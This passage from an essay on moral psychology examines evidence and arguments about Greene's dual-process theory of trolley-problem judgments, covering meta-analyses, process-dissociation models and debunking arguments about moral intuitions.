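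The same sum can explain the patients' choices. If ventromedial damage keeps the learned value of −8.9 out of the decision, only the gain of 8 is left, so the patient pushes. If basolateral damage stops a patient from predicting outcomes, only the −8.9 is left, so he refuses to push however many people are on the track. Van Honk's group expected this refusal because experiments on rodents had suggested that planning depends on the same part of the amygdala.

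An experiment that Cushman published with colleagues in 2012 also fits the theory. People's blood vessels tightened when they performed pretend acts of violence that they knew were harmless, such as firing a fake gun at the experimenter. Since they expected no harm, the aversion seems to be a response to the act itself rather than to its predicted results.

In this later version, both systems use values, but one assigns value to the act and the other, the model-based system, to its results. The conflict on the footbridge is therefore no longer between emotion and reason. The model-based system can predict that five people will die, but the prediction would not matter to us unless we already cared whether people died.

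Hardly anyone has ever pushed a person off a bridge, so the theory works only if the bad value of pushing spreads from playground shoves, or if we learn it from stories and from watching other people. That is plausible, but it leaves researchers free to say that pushing has a worse history than opening a trapdoor when their only evidence is usually that people object to it more. Quinlan and Cohen complain that dual-process theory has never specified how the two processes compete, so it cannot predict how many people will push. In the example, the woman's refusal depends on counting each life as 2. If each life counted as 3, pushing would gain 12 and the same theory would predict that she pushes the man.

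## Does slower thinking produce more utilitarian answers?

A widow asks the nurse who sat with her husband whether he suffered at the end. He did, but the truth would only hurt her, and nobody else will ever tell her. Most people immediately think the nurse should say he died peacefully. A utilitarian agrees, because the lie spares the widow pain and harms nobody. Telling the truth would require the nurse to follow a strict rule against lying, which most people would find harder.

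In the footbridge case, people immediately feel that pushing the man is wrong, and according to Greene's theory, they reach the utilitarian answer only by reasoning. Cases about white lies suggest another explanation of his results. People may need to reason whenever they give an answer that feels wrong at first, and in the cases Greene studied, that answer happened to be the utilitarian one.

### White lies in the scanner

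Kahane, Wiech and colleagues (2012) tested this explanation in *The neural basis of intuitive and counterintuitive moral judgment*. They asked 18 people for their unreflective answers to a set of dilemmas. At least 12 of the 18 gave the rule-based answer in eight dilemmas, mostly Greene's, and the utilitarian answer in another ten, most of which set a lesser duty, such as not lying, against a better outcome. Sixteen other people then answered all the dilemmas in a scanner and rated how difficult each one was.

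| Dilemma | Answer most people give without reflection | Answer that goes against it |
|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | Don't push (follows a rule) | Push (utilitarian) |
| White lie | Lie (utilitarian) | Tell the truth (follows a rule) |

If Greene's theory holds for moral judgment in general, pushing the man should resemble telling the lie, since both are utilitarian. Kahane's group expected pushing to resemble telling the truth, since both are counterintuitive, and their results mostly fit that. Participants found the unpopular answer harder in both kinds of dilemma, but they did not find utilitarian answers harder than rule-based ones overall. Almost all the differences in brain activity between pushing and refusing depended on whether an answer was intuitive, not on whether it was utilitarian. People who gave utilitarian answers in one kind of dilemma were no more likely to give them in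 the other.

However, the experiment separated the content of a judgment from how easy it felt, but not from its speed, because participants took as long over the popular answers as over the unpopular ones. With only sixteen participants, it could also have missed real differences.

In *On the Wrong Track* (2012), Kahane reports that Greene told him privately that the theory was really about intuitive and counterintuitive judgments in general. Kahane thought this made the theory close to a truism and no help to utilitarianism. In 2014 Greene and two colleagues published a reply that questioned the brain-scan evidence and offered new evidence that the utilitarian answer was not the more intuitive one in these cases. It is therefore still disputed whether white lies reverse the pattern.

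Kahane also suggested that people who deliberate about the footbridge case are weighing a duty to save lives against a duty not to harm, which is how Ross thought we make moral decisions. Their effort can hardly go into working out that five is more than one, since the people who refuse to push know that too. Patients with ventromedial damage even reach the utilitarian answer faster than healthy people do.

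Deliberation may not lead people to push the man, even if everyone who would push him has deliberated first. Suppose 100 people consider the case. Seventy answer at once, and all of them refuse. The other thirty stop to think, and then twenty refuse and ten say they would push. Everyone who would push has deliberated, but two-thirds of those who deliberated refuse. The ten may also have been inclined to push before they started thinking. To find out whether thinking changes people's answers, researchers have to make some people think more or less than they otherwise would.

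### Making people think more, or less

Greene's experiment in which students looked for fives was an early attempt. Researchers have since run dozens of others, using four methods:

- Under cognitive load, people do a second task while they answer, such as remembering a pattern of dots.
- Depletion tires or stresses people beforehand. William Killgore and colleagues kept 26 people awake for 53 hours, and another team used hard cycling.
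- Induction encourages people to reflect or to trust their gut. The experimenter may simply tell them to, or first give them puzzles like the one about the bat and ball.
- Time restriction imposes a deadline, or makes people wait before they answer.

In 2012 Joseph Paxton, Lyle Ungar and Greene found that people gave more utilitarian answers after solving puzzles with tempting wrong answers, but other researchers have had trouble reproducing the result.

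In 2024 the philosopher Paul Rehren combined the results of 68 studies with 14,003 participants in a meta-analysis. Because the studies used different scales, he converted each result into a common measure called *g*:

*g* = (average utilitarian score with more thinking − average with less thinking) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out people's scores are. Suppose people rate pushing the man from 1 (completely wrong) to 9 (completely acceptable), with a standard deviation of 2.5. If thinking carefully raises the average from 4.0 to 4.5, *g* is 0.5 ÷ 2.5 = 0.20, which psychologists usually call a small effect. Rehren also applied a standard correction for small samples.

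The average effect across all the studies was 0.06, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.12. That is a rise of 0.15 points on the nine-point scale. If half of people would otherwise give the utilitarian answer, about 52 in 100 would give it after thinking more. The *p*-value was 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. If thinking more made no difference, chance alone would produce an average at least this far from zero about 6% of the time.

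Even this small average is probably too high, because studies are more likely to be published when they find what researchers expect. Among the small published studies, Rehren found hardly any in which thinking reduced utilitarian answers, although chance should have produced some. When he used a standard method to fill in the 17 results that seemed missing, the average fell to −0.02. Another method gave −0.11, which would mean thinking makes people slightly less utilitarian, but that method tends to correct too much.

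| Results included | Average *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.06 | 0.00 to 0.12 |
| All, with 17 missing results filled in | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.05 |
| Only dilemmas like the footbridge | 0.03 | −0.06 to 0.13 |
| Studies that confirmed their method worked | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.21 |
| Students | 0.15 | 0.03 to 0.27 |
| Europeans | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.24 |
| Studies that combined several methods | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.00 |

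Greene's theory predicts the clearest effect in dilemmas like the footbridge, where emotion and calculation conflict most, but the average effect there was close to zero. It rose only slightly, to 0.05, when Rehren kept just the cases that people really disagree about. Students and Europeans did show an effect, but no version of the theory predicts that they differ from anyone else. Rehren looked at about twenty subgroups, so chance could easily have produced one of these results.

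The best evidence for Greene comes from studies in which researchers checked whether their method worked, for example by confirming that people told to reflect took longer to answer. In these studies, thinking more made people slightly more utilitarian, as Greene predicts. However, the effect was not reliably larger than in the other studies, and Rehren did not correct it for missing results. Studies that combined several methods should have changed people's thinking the most, but their participants became slightly less utilitarian on average when they thought more.

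A defender of the theory can object that remembering dots or hurrying may not stop people from deliberating. Rehren answered that such experiments would then be uninformative and could not support the theory either. He gave much the same reply to the objections that many of the studies were too small and that sacrificial dilemmas are a poor measure of utilitarian judgment. He conceded that he had left out experiments that changed people's mood, though the two he knew of did not clearly support Greene.

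These replies are fair, but the results varied much more from study to study than chance can explain. Thinking may increase utilitarian answers in some cases and reduce them in others, which the average would not show.

### When distraction makes people more willing to kill

Most experiments could hide such differences because the rule-based answer is nearly always "no" and nearly always means doing nothing. Cummins and Cummins (2012), in *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, pointed out that people in a hurry may say no to any difficult proposal, and an experimenter would then mistake their caution for a moral rule. Cummins and Cummins also found that people answered faster when a rule conflicted with the better outcome, although under Greene's theory this conflict should slow them down.

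Zheng, Wang and Tian (2025), in *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?*, separated doing nothing from following a rule. They gave 102 university students two versions of four dilemmas. In one version of the trolley case, you decide whether to press the lever that turns the trolley onto one worker. In the other, your friend is about to press it and you decide whether to stop him, so you give the utilitarian answer by doing nothing. While they decided, half the students had to remember a complicated pattern of dots and the rest had to remember an easy one.

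When the students had to act, those with the complicated pattern made the sacrifice 71% of the time, compared with 57% for those with the easy one. This is the opposite of what Greene's theory predicts. When they only had to let their friend act, the figures were 70% and 75%, too close to show a real difference.

The researchers suggest that people with time to think dwell on their own responsibility for the death, which makes them less willing to cause it, and that distraction prevents this. In a second experiment with 100 students, the person who would die was a relative, such as a brother stuck in the mouth of a flooding cave. The distracted students were again more willing to make the sacrifice, by 50% to 34%.

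Both experiments were small, and they asked students what they would do rather than what was right. Distracted students may simply have answered more carelessly. But the explanation is plausible, because thinking about a killing can bring to mind reasons against it as well as the number of people it would save.

### What people answer first

The psychologists Bence Bago and Wim De Neys (2019) tested more directly whether people change their minds. In their two-response method, people first answer a dilemma against a deadline while remembering a pattern of dots, which leaves them little chance to deliberate. They then see the same dilemma again and can take as long as they like over their final answer.

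In four studies, Bago and De Neys found that when people's final answer was the utilitarian one, sacrificing one person to save several, it had also been their first answer in over 70% of cases. If people reached utilitarian answers by correcting a quick moral reaction, most of them should have refused at first.

This seems to show that people can favor saving more lives as immediately as they object to killing. The method isn't perfect, since a few seconds may be enough to compare five deaths with one. But if the comparison is that easy, it can't be the slow, effortful part of utilitarian judgment.

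Bago and De Neys proposed that people have both utilitarian and commonsense intuitions from the start, and that the stronger one determines their first answer. When the two are almost equally strong, people are more likely to think again, and they may then change their answer in either direction. This could explain why distraction has inconsistent effects, since a distracted person follows the stronger intuition, which varies with the person and the case.

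In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), Greene accepted part of this criticism, agreeing that sacrificial dilemmas do not set a fast process against a slow one. He still thought they involve two distinct processes, mainly because damage to different parts of the brain changes people's answers in opposite ways. His position is reasonable, but in adopting it he gives up the idea that made his theory attractive to utilitarians, which is that people reach utilitarian answers by thinking harder.

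### Do better reasoners give more utilitarian answers?

Utilitarians can still point to differences between people. People who do well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, tend to give more utilitarian answers to dilemmas. So do people who say they enjoy difficult thinking, while people who say they trust their intuitions tend to give fewer. Patil and colleagues (2021) found the same link between reasoning and utilitarian answers in eight studies that used many measures of reasoning.

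These correlations have held up better than the experiments, but they don't show that reasoning changes anyone's answer. Baron and colleagues (2015), in *Why Does the Cognitive Reflection Test (Sometimes) Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, suggest that reflective people may see a dilemma differently from the start, and so have no first reaction to correct. The two-response results fit this idea.

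Intelligence doesn't seem to predict utilitarian answers either. In 2020 Dries Bostyn and colleagues combined three studies in which 675 people took intelligence tests and answered sacrificial dilemmas. The correlation between test scores and utilitarian answers was −0.02, which means there was almost no relationship. They concluded that if reasoning is involved, people's willingness to think matters rather than their ability.

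Gouiran and Cova (2024), in *Intellectually Rigorous but Morally Tolerant*, offer a different explanation. Most experiments ask whether the sacrifice is acceptable, but a utilitarian thinks it is required. They cite two studies by Edward Royzman and colleagues, in which people who scored higher on the reflection test were more likely to call the sacrifice permissible but optional (correlations of 0.17 and 0.29) and no more likely to call it required (−0.03 and −0.13).

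Gouiran and Cova suspected that reflective people are simply less inclined to condemn. They tested this with stories about minor wrongs that had nothing in their favor, so that there were no competing considerations to weigh. In two studies with 455 and 428 participants, reflective people judged these wrongs less harshly, and this leniency helped explain why they also accepted more sacrifices.

In related studies, reflective people were also less likely to condemn a rich man who keeps his fortune when he could give most of it to charity. Leniency explains this better than the view that reflection makes people utilitarian, because a person who reasoned her way to Singer's strong principle would condemn the rich man more.

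### Caring about outcomes and objecting to harm

A person might approve of pushing the man because she cares about the five or because harming people doesn't bother her much, and her answer is the same either way. In 2013 Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski used process dissociation, a method from memory research, to tell these two reasons apart.

They added dilemmas in which the harm does no net good. For example, a dilemma in which torturing a man is the only way to stop a bomb that will kill many people might be paired with one in which it is the only way to stop a paint bomb that will make a mess. Someone who cares about outcomes will accept the first torture and reject the second, while someone who objects to torture itself will reject both.

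The method estimates two numbers between 0 and 1. *U* is the probability that concern for the outcome decides a person's answer. *D* is the probability that she rejects the harm because it is harmful, when concern for the outcome has not decided the matter. If the harm does no net good, both tendencies lead her to reject it:

P(reject harm that does no net good) = *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*

If the harm does more good than bad, only the objection to harm leads her to reject it:

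P(reject harm that does net good) = (1 − *U*) × *D*

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves *U*. Dividing the second by 1 − *U* then gives *D*.

Suppose Beth rejects harm 80% of the time when it does no net good and 40% of the time when it does. Then *U* = 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40, and *D* = 0.40 ÷ 0.60 = 0.67. Carl also rejects harm 40% of the time when it does net good, but only 45% of the time when it doesn't.

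| | Rejects pointless harm | Rejects beneficial harm | *U* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beth | 80% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Carl | 45% | 40% | 0.05 | 0.42 |

Carl hardly responds to outcomes, and he accepts the beneficial harm mainly because he doesn't much mind harm of any kind. But in an ordinary experiment, he would look as utilitarian as Beth.

Some results from this method support Greene. Conway and Gawronski found that people who had to remember a string of characters had a lower *U* but about the same *D*. Patil's group found that good reasoners had a higher *U* without a lower *D*, so they were not simply less troubled by harm. However, people who do well on logic puzzles, rather than arithmetic ones, tend to score higher on both, which suggests that reflection can strengthen moral rules too. Rehren combined 12 studies that had changed how much people think and measured *U*. The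 average effect size (*g*) was 0.11, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.23, which is again in Greene's direction but too uncertain to rely on.

Process dissociation can't distinguish an objection to harm from a preference for doing nothing, because refusing to harm still means refusing to act. In 2017, Gawronski and colleagues therefore developed the CNI model, which separately estimates sensitivity to consequences (*C*), sensitivity to moral norms (*N*) and a general preference for inaction (*I*). To estimate all three, they added dilemmas in which a norm requires someone to act. When they distracted people with a memory task, *C* did not fall, but *I* rose. The apparent drop in concern for outcomes may therefore have been a reluctance to act. However, the students in Zheng's experiment became more willing to act when distracted.

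Kara-Yakoubian (2025) reports a more recent experiment with the same model in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*. After thinking about the reasons for their choices, people became more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences. Greene's theory predicts the reverse.

### What the equations assume

Quinlan and Cohen argue that none of these methods can test Greene's theory, because they all take parts of it for granted. They say that labelling answers utilitarian or deontological assumes that people use only those two kinds of reasoning, that each kind always leads to the same answer, and that nobody makes mistakes. If half the participants say they would turn a trolley, researchers conclude that half reasoned in a utilitarian way. But the participants might have answered at random, or asked themselves what a good person would do.

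The most serious problem with process dissociation is its assumption about mistakes. Suppose Dana cares only about saving as many lives as possible but misreads one dilemma in ten and gives the wrong answer. She rejects pointless harm 90% of the time and beneficial harm 10% of the time. The equations give *U* = 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 and *D* = 0.10 ÷ 0.20 = 0.50. This *D* score indicates a substantial objection to harm that she doesn't have, because the equations have no separate term for mistakes. Quinlan and Cohen say the CNI model has the same fault.

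Greene's theory can be tested, although its critics call it unfalsifiable. It predicted that distraction would reduce utilitarian answers, and on average distraction barely does so, if at all. That result counts against the theory even if the labels are crude. The critics have a stronger case against the numbers, since a change in *D* may mean that people were confused rather than that they cared more about a rule.

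In *The Decision Process Scale (DPS)*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2026) asked people how they had decided. After each dilemma, participants rated twelve statements from 0 to 100, including ones about how much they had trusted their gut and how carefully they had compared the pros and cons. People who relied more on rules did not necessarily rely less on costs and benefits, and people who deliberated more did not necessarily use less intuition. We often misjudge our own reasons, so these reports can't settle how people decide, but they fit badly with the idea that two opposed kinds of thinking compete until one wins.

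A dilemma with only two answers forces people to choose one side, however they reach their decision. In 2022 Ricardo Guzmán and colleagues published a dilemma that allows compromises. Two countries are at war, and the side that is certain to win can end the war sooner by bombing civilians. If it drops no bombs, six million soldiers will die. If it kills four million civilians, the enemy will surrender at once and almost no soldiers will die. It can also choose anything in between, saving six soldiers for every four civilians it kills.

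Someone who only counts lives should choose the full bombing, which would result in four million deaths instead of six million, while someone who accepts an absolute constraint against killing civilians should choose no bombing. Many participants chose a point in between. For example, killing two million civilians would leave three million soldiers to die, for a total of five million deaths. When the researchers varied how many soldiers each civilian death would save, participants adjusted their answers consistently. The researchers concluded that people can intuitively trade moral values off against each other. These compromise answers are hard to explain as one process overruling another, but someone who weighs duties as Ross described might well give them.

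The philosopher Joshua Knobe argued in 2026 that the same person often has both conflicting intuitions at once. If he is right, a woman who refuses to push the man off the bridge may also feel that she ought to save the five, and she may still have both intuitions after thinking for an hour.

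## Should the footbridge intuition count against utilitarianism?

A woman may think for an hour and still feel both that she must not push the man and that she ought to save the five. She then has to decide which feeling to trust. If pushing him is wrong, act utilitarianism is false. Peter Singer and Joshua Greene have tried to show that the feeling against pushing deserves little weight, by explaining where it comes from.

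Philosophers call this a debunking argument. If you believe it is ten o'clock and then learn that the clock you looked at has stopped, you should no longer rely on your belief, although it may be ten. Similarly, a debunking argument can take away a reason for thinking it wrong to push the man, but it can't show that pushing him is right.

### Three arguments for distrust

Singer appealed to evolution in "Ethics and Intuitions" (2005):

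1. For most of human history people could hurt each other only at close range, and natural selection gave us an immediate aversion to doing so. (Scientific)
2. The aversion spread because it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not it was morally correct. (Scientific)
3. We should not rely on a moral belief that has this kind of cause. (Philosophical, since it is about what counts as evidence)
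4. So we should not rely on the belief that pushing the man is wrong.

Greene's main argument, in "The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul" (2008) and later work, is about what sets the feeling off:

1. People object to killing the man partly because the killer would use the force of her own muscles. (Scientific)
2. Whether she uses her muscles makes no difference to whether the killing is wrong. (Moral)
3. So the objection depends partly on something that doesn't matter, and we should trust it less.

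Greene (2014), in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, added a more general argument, which compares quick reactions to a camera's automatic settings:

1. Automatic reactions work well only on problems for which evolution, culture or our own experience has prepared us. (Partly scientific, partly moral)
2. Climate change, global poverty and runaway trolleys are not such problems. (Scientific)
3. Automatic reactions produce rule-based judgments, and deliberation produces utilitarian ones. (Scientific)
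4. So on unfamiliar problems we should trust utilitarian judgments more.

The first premise is partly moral. An experiment can show that a habit fails to adjust to new circumstances, but we have to decide what a good answer would be before we can call the habitual one a mistake.

### Berker's objection

Selim Berker, a philosopher at Harvard, thought that Greene's argument about muscles was the best available and that the brain scans contributed nothing to it. In *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, Berker (2009) pointed out that the argument depends only on a claim about which features people respond to and a judgment about whether those features matter. It would be just as good if the reaction to pushing turned out to come from the same part of the brain as long division.

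The scans would matter if emotional judgments were less reliable than unemotional ones, but Berker saw no good reason to believe this. Even if emotions work by shortcuts, and shortcuts often mislead us, some shortcuts are perfect. To find out whether 4,731 is divisible by three, you can add up its digits and see whether three divides the sum. We know this method never fails because we can check the answer by dividing. To call a moral reaction a bad shortcut, we would first have to know the right moral answers, and the two sides disagree about those.

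Patients with ventromedial damage are more willing to push the man, and Greene uses them as evidence for his theory. He then advises the rest of us to discount the reactions these patients lack. But as Berker also points out, many such patients make choices in their own lives that are disastrous by any standard.

Greene replied in a set of notes on Berker's paper and again in the 2014 article. He accepted that the argument about muscles needs a moral premise, but thought hardly anyone would dispute it. If a friend phoned from the trolley tracks for advice, you wouldn't ask whether he would have to push the man or could use a switch. Philosophers had spent decades looking for a principle behind people's judgments, but it took experiments to discover that the judgments depend on this difference.

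This is a good defence of experiments, but the experiments in question are surveys. Peter Königs, who reviewed the exchange in 2018, thought Greene had largely conceded Berker's point by relying on them. The survey results would stand even if the theory of two kinds of thinking were completely wrong.

Greene did use the theory to answer one objection. Berker had said that a critic could object that utilitarian judgments ignore things that matter, such as the difference between one person and another. Greene answered that utilitarian judgments are less open to this kind of objection because people reach them by consciously applying a principle, whereas people who refuse to push often can't say what principle they are following.

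Königs found this unconvincing, and he was right. A quick reaction may be mistaken without its speed being the reason, and a principle applied slowly and consciously may still leave something out. He imagined that the one person on the side track is your own child. A utilitarian will tell you to turn the trolley anyway, and most people will think she has missed something, however carefully she reasoned.

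He did not agree with Berker about everything, though. Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell had observed that Greene's opponents accept his moral premise, since nobody who believes in constraints thinks the use of muscular force matters morally. Greene's argument can therefore trouble his opponents on their own terms, whereas the complaint about the child depends on a premise utilitarians will deny, that it matters whose child is on the track.

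### Taking the muscles out of the case

If the use of muscles fully explained the intuition against pushing the man, people wouldn't object to dropping him through a trapdoor. In Greene's experiments, the trapdoor removed only about two-fifths of the objections, so the rest need a different explanation.

Berker suggested cases that the experimenters had not tried. You might make the man jump by threatening him with a knife or threatening his family, or trick him into stepping backwards off the bridge. Peter Railton described a similar case to his students, in which you beckon to a large man and he steps in front of the trolley. Most of the students thought this was wrong, even though you never touch him. Or suppose the surgeon with five dying patients has a robot that will remove the healthy man's organs when she presses a button. Probably few people would think better of her for using it.

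In all these cases, somebody uses a person's body, without his consent, to save others. That is much closer to what believers in constraints say they object to, and it is not obviously irrelevant. Berker accused Greene of switching between two descriptions of the difference between dilemmas. Greene's early experiments sorted them by whether the agent creates a new threat that seriously injures a particular person, but when he argued that the difference didn't matter, he spoke of harm "up close and personal". Most of us will agree that closeness doesn't matter, but creating a new threat to somebody may matter a good deal.

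Greene needs a second debunking argument to deal with what is left, and he offered one in *Moral Tribes* (2013). He proposed that the brain has an alarm that responds to our plans for violence. The alarm can follow the chain of steps from an act to its goal, so it detects harm that is a means to that goal. It misses side effects because they branch off the chain. On this view, a processing limit explains why we object more to killing a man as a means than to killing him as a side effect. Even if this is true, the alarm may be detecting something that matters morally, since missing one kind of harm doesn't make it wrong about the other.

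The argument about muscles also doesn't settle which verdict to change. Dale and Gawronski (2022), in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, point out that if the footbridge and the switch differ only in a way that doesn't matter, people are making a mistake in one of the two cases, but it could be either. The push may make us too squeamish, or the switch may make it too easy to forget that we are killing somebody, which is roughly what Thomson came to think.

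People who see both cases side by side divide in the same way. Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2016), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, found that participants who considered the cases together tended to judge them more consistently, giving up the distinction between intended harm and side effects. Some took the utilitarian view and approved of acting in both cases, while others rejected acting in both.

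### If evolution discredits one intuition, does it discredit them all?

Singer's argument faces a problem because evolution can explain the beliefs that utilitarians need as easily as the ones they want to discard. An animal that did not mind pain would leave its paw in the fire, so it is no surprise that we think pain is bad. Parents who did not care about their children left fewer descendants, and concern for others could have grown from concern for their children. If we should distrust every moral belief with an evolutionary cause, we should also distrust the belief that suffering matters.

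Richard Joyce and Sharon Street have developed evolutionary arguments with much wider conclusions. Joyce concluded that none of our moral beliefs is justified. Street concluded that none of our beliefs about value would be justified if value existed independently of what we think about it. Neither conclusion helps a utilitarian argue against Ross.

In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer tried to show that evolutionary explanations don't undermine utilitarian and commonsense intuitions equally. They defended Sidgwick's principle of benevolence, that each of us should regard anyone else's good as much as our own. Natural selection favours creatures that care about themselves, their relatives, their allies and perhaps their group. It would work against a creature that gave equal weight to a stranger on another continent, because it would be helping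 its competitors. They argued that evolution therefore doesn't explain why thoughtful people in different times and places have accepted the principle.

Their own explanation is that we grasp the principle of benevolence by reason. Our ancestors evolved the ability to reason because it helped them find food and avoid danger, but the same ability lets us do advanced mathematics, which was no use to them. They proposed that we may rely on a moral intuition if it still seems self-evident after careful reflection, if other careful thinkers independently agree, and if we have no good explanation of it as the product of something unconnected with truth, such as natural selection. They thought benevolence meets all three conditions. Egoism fails the third, since evolution would make us think we have special reason to look after ourselves. If that is right, it removes the conflict between benevolence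 and self-interest that Sidgwick could not resolve.

Guy Kahane replied in "Evolution and Impartiality" (2014) that exempting this one principle is not enough. The principle requires us to count everybody's good equally, but it doesn't specify what is good. Utilitarians must also believe something like "pain is bad and pleasure is good", and few beliefs have a more obvious evolutionary explanation. If the argument is strong enough to discredit our aversion to pushing people, it may also discredit this belief, leaving utilitarians with no account of what to promote.

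A utilitarian can reply that we don't need to trust an evolved belief that pain is bad, because we can feel how bad it is. Evolution explains why fire hurts, but someone whose hand is burning experiences the badness directly. This is persuasive for one's own pain, and it gives utilitarians an advantage, since nobody can feel the wrongness of breaking a secret promise in the same way. But Ross, who rejected utilitarianism, also accepted that suffering is bad and that we have a duty to relieve it. Utilitarianism adds that nothing else matters, and neither the experience of pain nor the principle of benevolence can establish that.

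The absence of a biological explanation for impartiality also does not show that reason must be its cause. Religions that preach love for all mankind have sought converts for two thousand years, and people may have learned impartiality from them. De Lazari-Radek and Singer would have to rule out this explanation too, since their third condition covers any cause unconnected with truth.

### Can gut reactions be expertise?

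Greene's argument about unfamiliar problems is more cautious than Singer's, because it lets us rely on quick reactions in most of life. He illustrates it with a brother and sister who sleep together, using reliable contraception, and are happy about it afterwards. Most people think this is wrong. Greene suggests that we react this way because inbreeding causes genetic illness, and that the reaction persists even when contraception has removed the danger.

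Railton disputed this picture of intuition in "The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tail" (2014). He argued that the emotional system keeps learning throughout life and can take in far more than we can put into words. An experienced nurse may feel that something is wrong with a patient before she can say what, and we would be foolish to ignore her just because she can't give a reason.

He compared the brother and sister to another pair, who play a round of Russian roulette for fun. Neither gets hurt, they enjoy it and they never do it again. We still think it was a terrible idea, and we are not confused, because they took an appalling risk and were lucky. The siblings who slept together also risked a great deal, including their relationship and their family. Our unease may reflect what we have learned about such risks, even if we are told that all went well.

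Railton's account is a good defence of trusting the reaction in real life, where nobody can guarantee a good outcome. It applies to the footbridge too, since experience teaches us that plans to throw somebody off a bridge usually end badly and that people who propose them are dangerous. But the philosopher's case stipulates that the plan will work. A reaction learned from years of real risks persists even when the risks are removed by stipulation, so Railton's account gives the utilitarian a reason to set the reaction aside in that one case.

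People may also have little moral expertise. Greene compares moral learning to finding out that a stove is hot, but Königs observes that a person who is wrong about capital punishment gets no such feedback. We do get feedback when we hurt people who cry or hit back, but much less when we never hear their complaints. Slave owners, for example, seem to have had confident intuitions about slavery.

### The data from the newer model

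Dale and Gawronski dispute the third premise of Greene's general argument, that rule-based judgments come from the automatic system and utilitarian ones from deliberation. They use the CNI model, which Gawronski helped develop, to measure respect for norms separately from reluctance to act.

If quick emotion produces rule-based judgments, people should follow norms more closely when they feel more personally involved. To test this, Gawronski and colleagues asked some participants whether an act was acceptable and others whether they would do it themselves. The second group was more reluctant to act, as Greene would expect, but less sensitive to norms. In another experiment, putting people in a good mood made them less sensitive to norms without making them more willing to act.

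A defender of Greene could say that reluctance to act is the real rule-based response, since "first, do no harm" is a rule. That would explain the result about involvement and why distracted participants became more reluctant. But it would not explain the result about good mood. If a good mood works by reducing our horror at harm, it should have reduced the reluctance, and it didn't. Dale and Gawronski conclude that Greene can account for each finding only with an assumption that contradicts his account of another.

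They admit that asking what people would do differs from asking what is acceptable in more than one way. Still, their conclusion fits Rehren's meta-analysis, in which thinking more hardly changed people's answers on average. They also argue, without relying on data, that even if utilitarian judgments come from a reliable system, it wouldn't follow that they are more reliable than judgments from the other system.

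Dale and Gawronski's evidence undermines Greene's way of deciding which of the two trolley verdicts to give up. It does not affect the argument about muscles, which does not rely on two systems.

### The taxi driver who lets it go

In *How Neuroscience Can Vindicate Moral Intuition*, Christopher Freiman (2015) accepts for the sake of argument that intuitions do not track moral truth, but argues that Greene's own principles would still require people to believe some of them.

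Suppose a passenger jumps out of a taxi without paying his $20 fare. The driver could spend three hours at the police station, or she could work those hours, earn $60 and give it to charity. She will never see him again, and letting one cheat go won't make other passengers bolder. A utilitarian driver therefore goes back to work. But every other driver faces the same choice, and if they all reason this way, passengers will learn that they can ride for free. Everyone is better off if enough drivers are furious with cheats and go after them, even at a loss.

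Greene agrees that anger at cheats is useful in this way. Freiman argues that it stops being useful once the driver sees it only as a useful device, because she can then notice each time that chasing this passenger does more harm than good. To keep chasing cheats, she has to think that they deserve to be punished. So Greene's utilitarians would need people to accept the intuition as correct in their private dealings and to save utilitarian reasoning for questions about institutions.

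A recovering alcoholic can stick to a rule he regards as a device, but he keeps it for his own sake. The driver loses by keeping hers, so she has more need of real conviction. If Freiman is right about her, something similar probably holds for the footbridge. People trust someone who would never consider pushing, and it is easier to be that person if you think pushing is wrong. This doesn't make the belief true, but it may give a utilitarian who has debunked the intuition good reason not to tell anyone.

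### Behind the veil of ignorance

Greene has also tried to change people's judgments without discrediting those judgments, by asking people to think impartially first. The method comes from Rawls, who thought we could find fair principles for a society by imagining what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would turn out to be.

In *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) ran seven experiments, four of them preregistered, with 6,261 participants. In the footbridge experiment, one group first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six people involved, which gave them a five in six chance of living if somebody pushed the man and a one in six chance if nobody did. They said what they would want from a purely selfish point of view, then read the ordinary footbridge case and judged whether pushing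 was acceptable. A control group saw only the ordinary case.

People who had done the exercise were more likely to approve of pushing. The exercise had the same effect on a real decision about which of two charities should receive a donation and on a case about self-driving cars. It also had this effect in a medical case, described in The Ladders, where a hospital could take one patient off oxygen to save nine earthquake victims.

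The exercise makes people do arithmetic and imagine themselves in other people's places, and either might explain the change. Huang and colleagues therefore ran a version of the car case with 735 participants, in which a car must either hit nine pedestrians or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger. Some participants imagined having a nine in ten chance of being a pedestrian, as they would if they were equally likely to be any of the ten people. Others imagined a nine in ten chance of being the passenger, so they did the same arithmetic without being impartial. The first group gave more utilitarian answers afterwards than the second.

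People like to be consistent, so this comparison alone could be explained by each group repeating the answer it had just reached from its odds. Huang and colleagues say that their experiments as a whole rule out such anchoring. But the effect may be fragile in other ways, since Bruno et al. (2023), in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, report that it seems to depend on the order in which people receive the information.

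Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* that these results support consequentialism. Paulo and Pölzler (2020) accept in *X-Phi and Impartiality Thought Experiments* that judgments from behind the veil can be evidence, provided the veil removes the influence of people's own circumstances and the results are robust.

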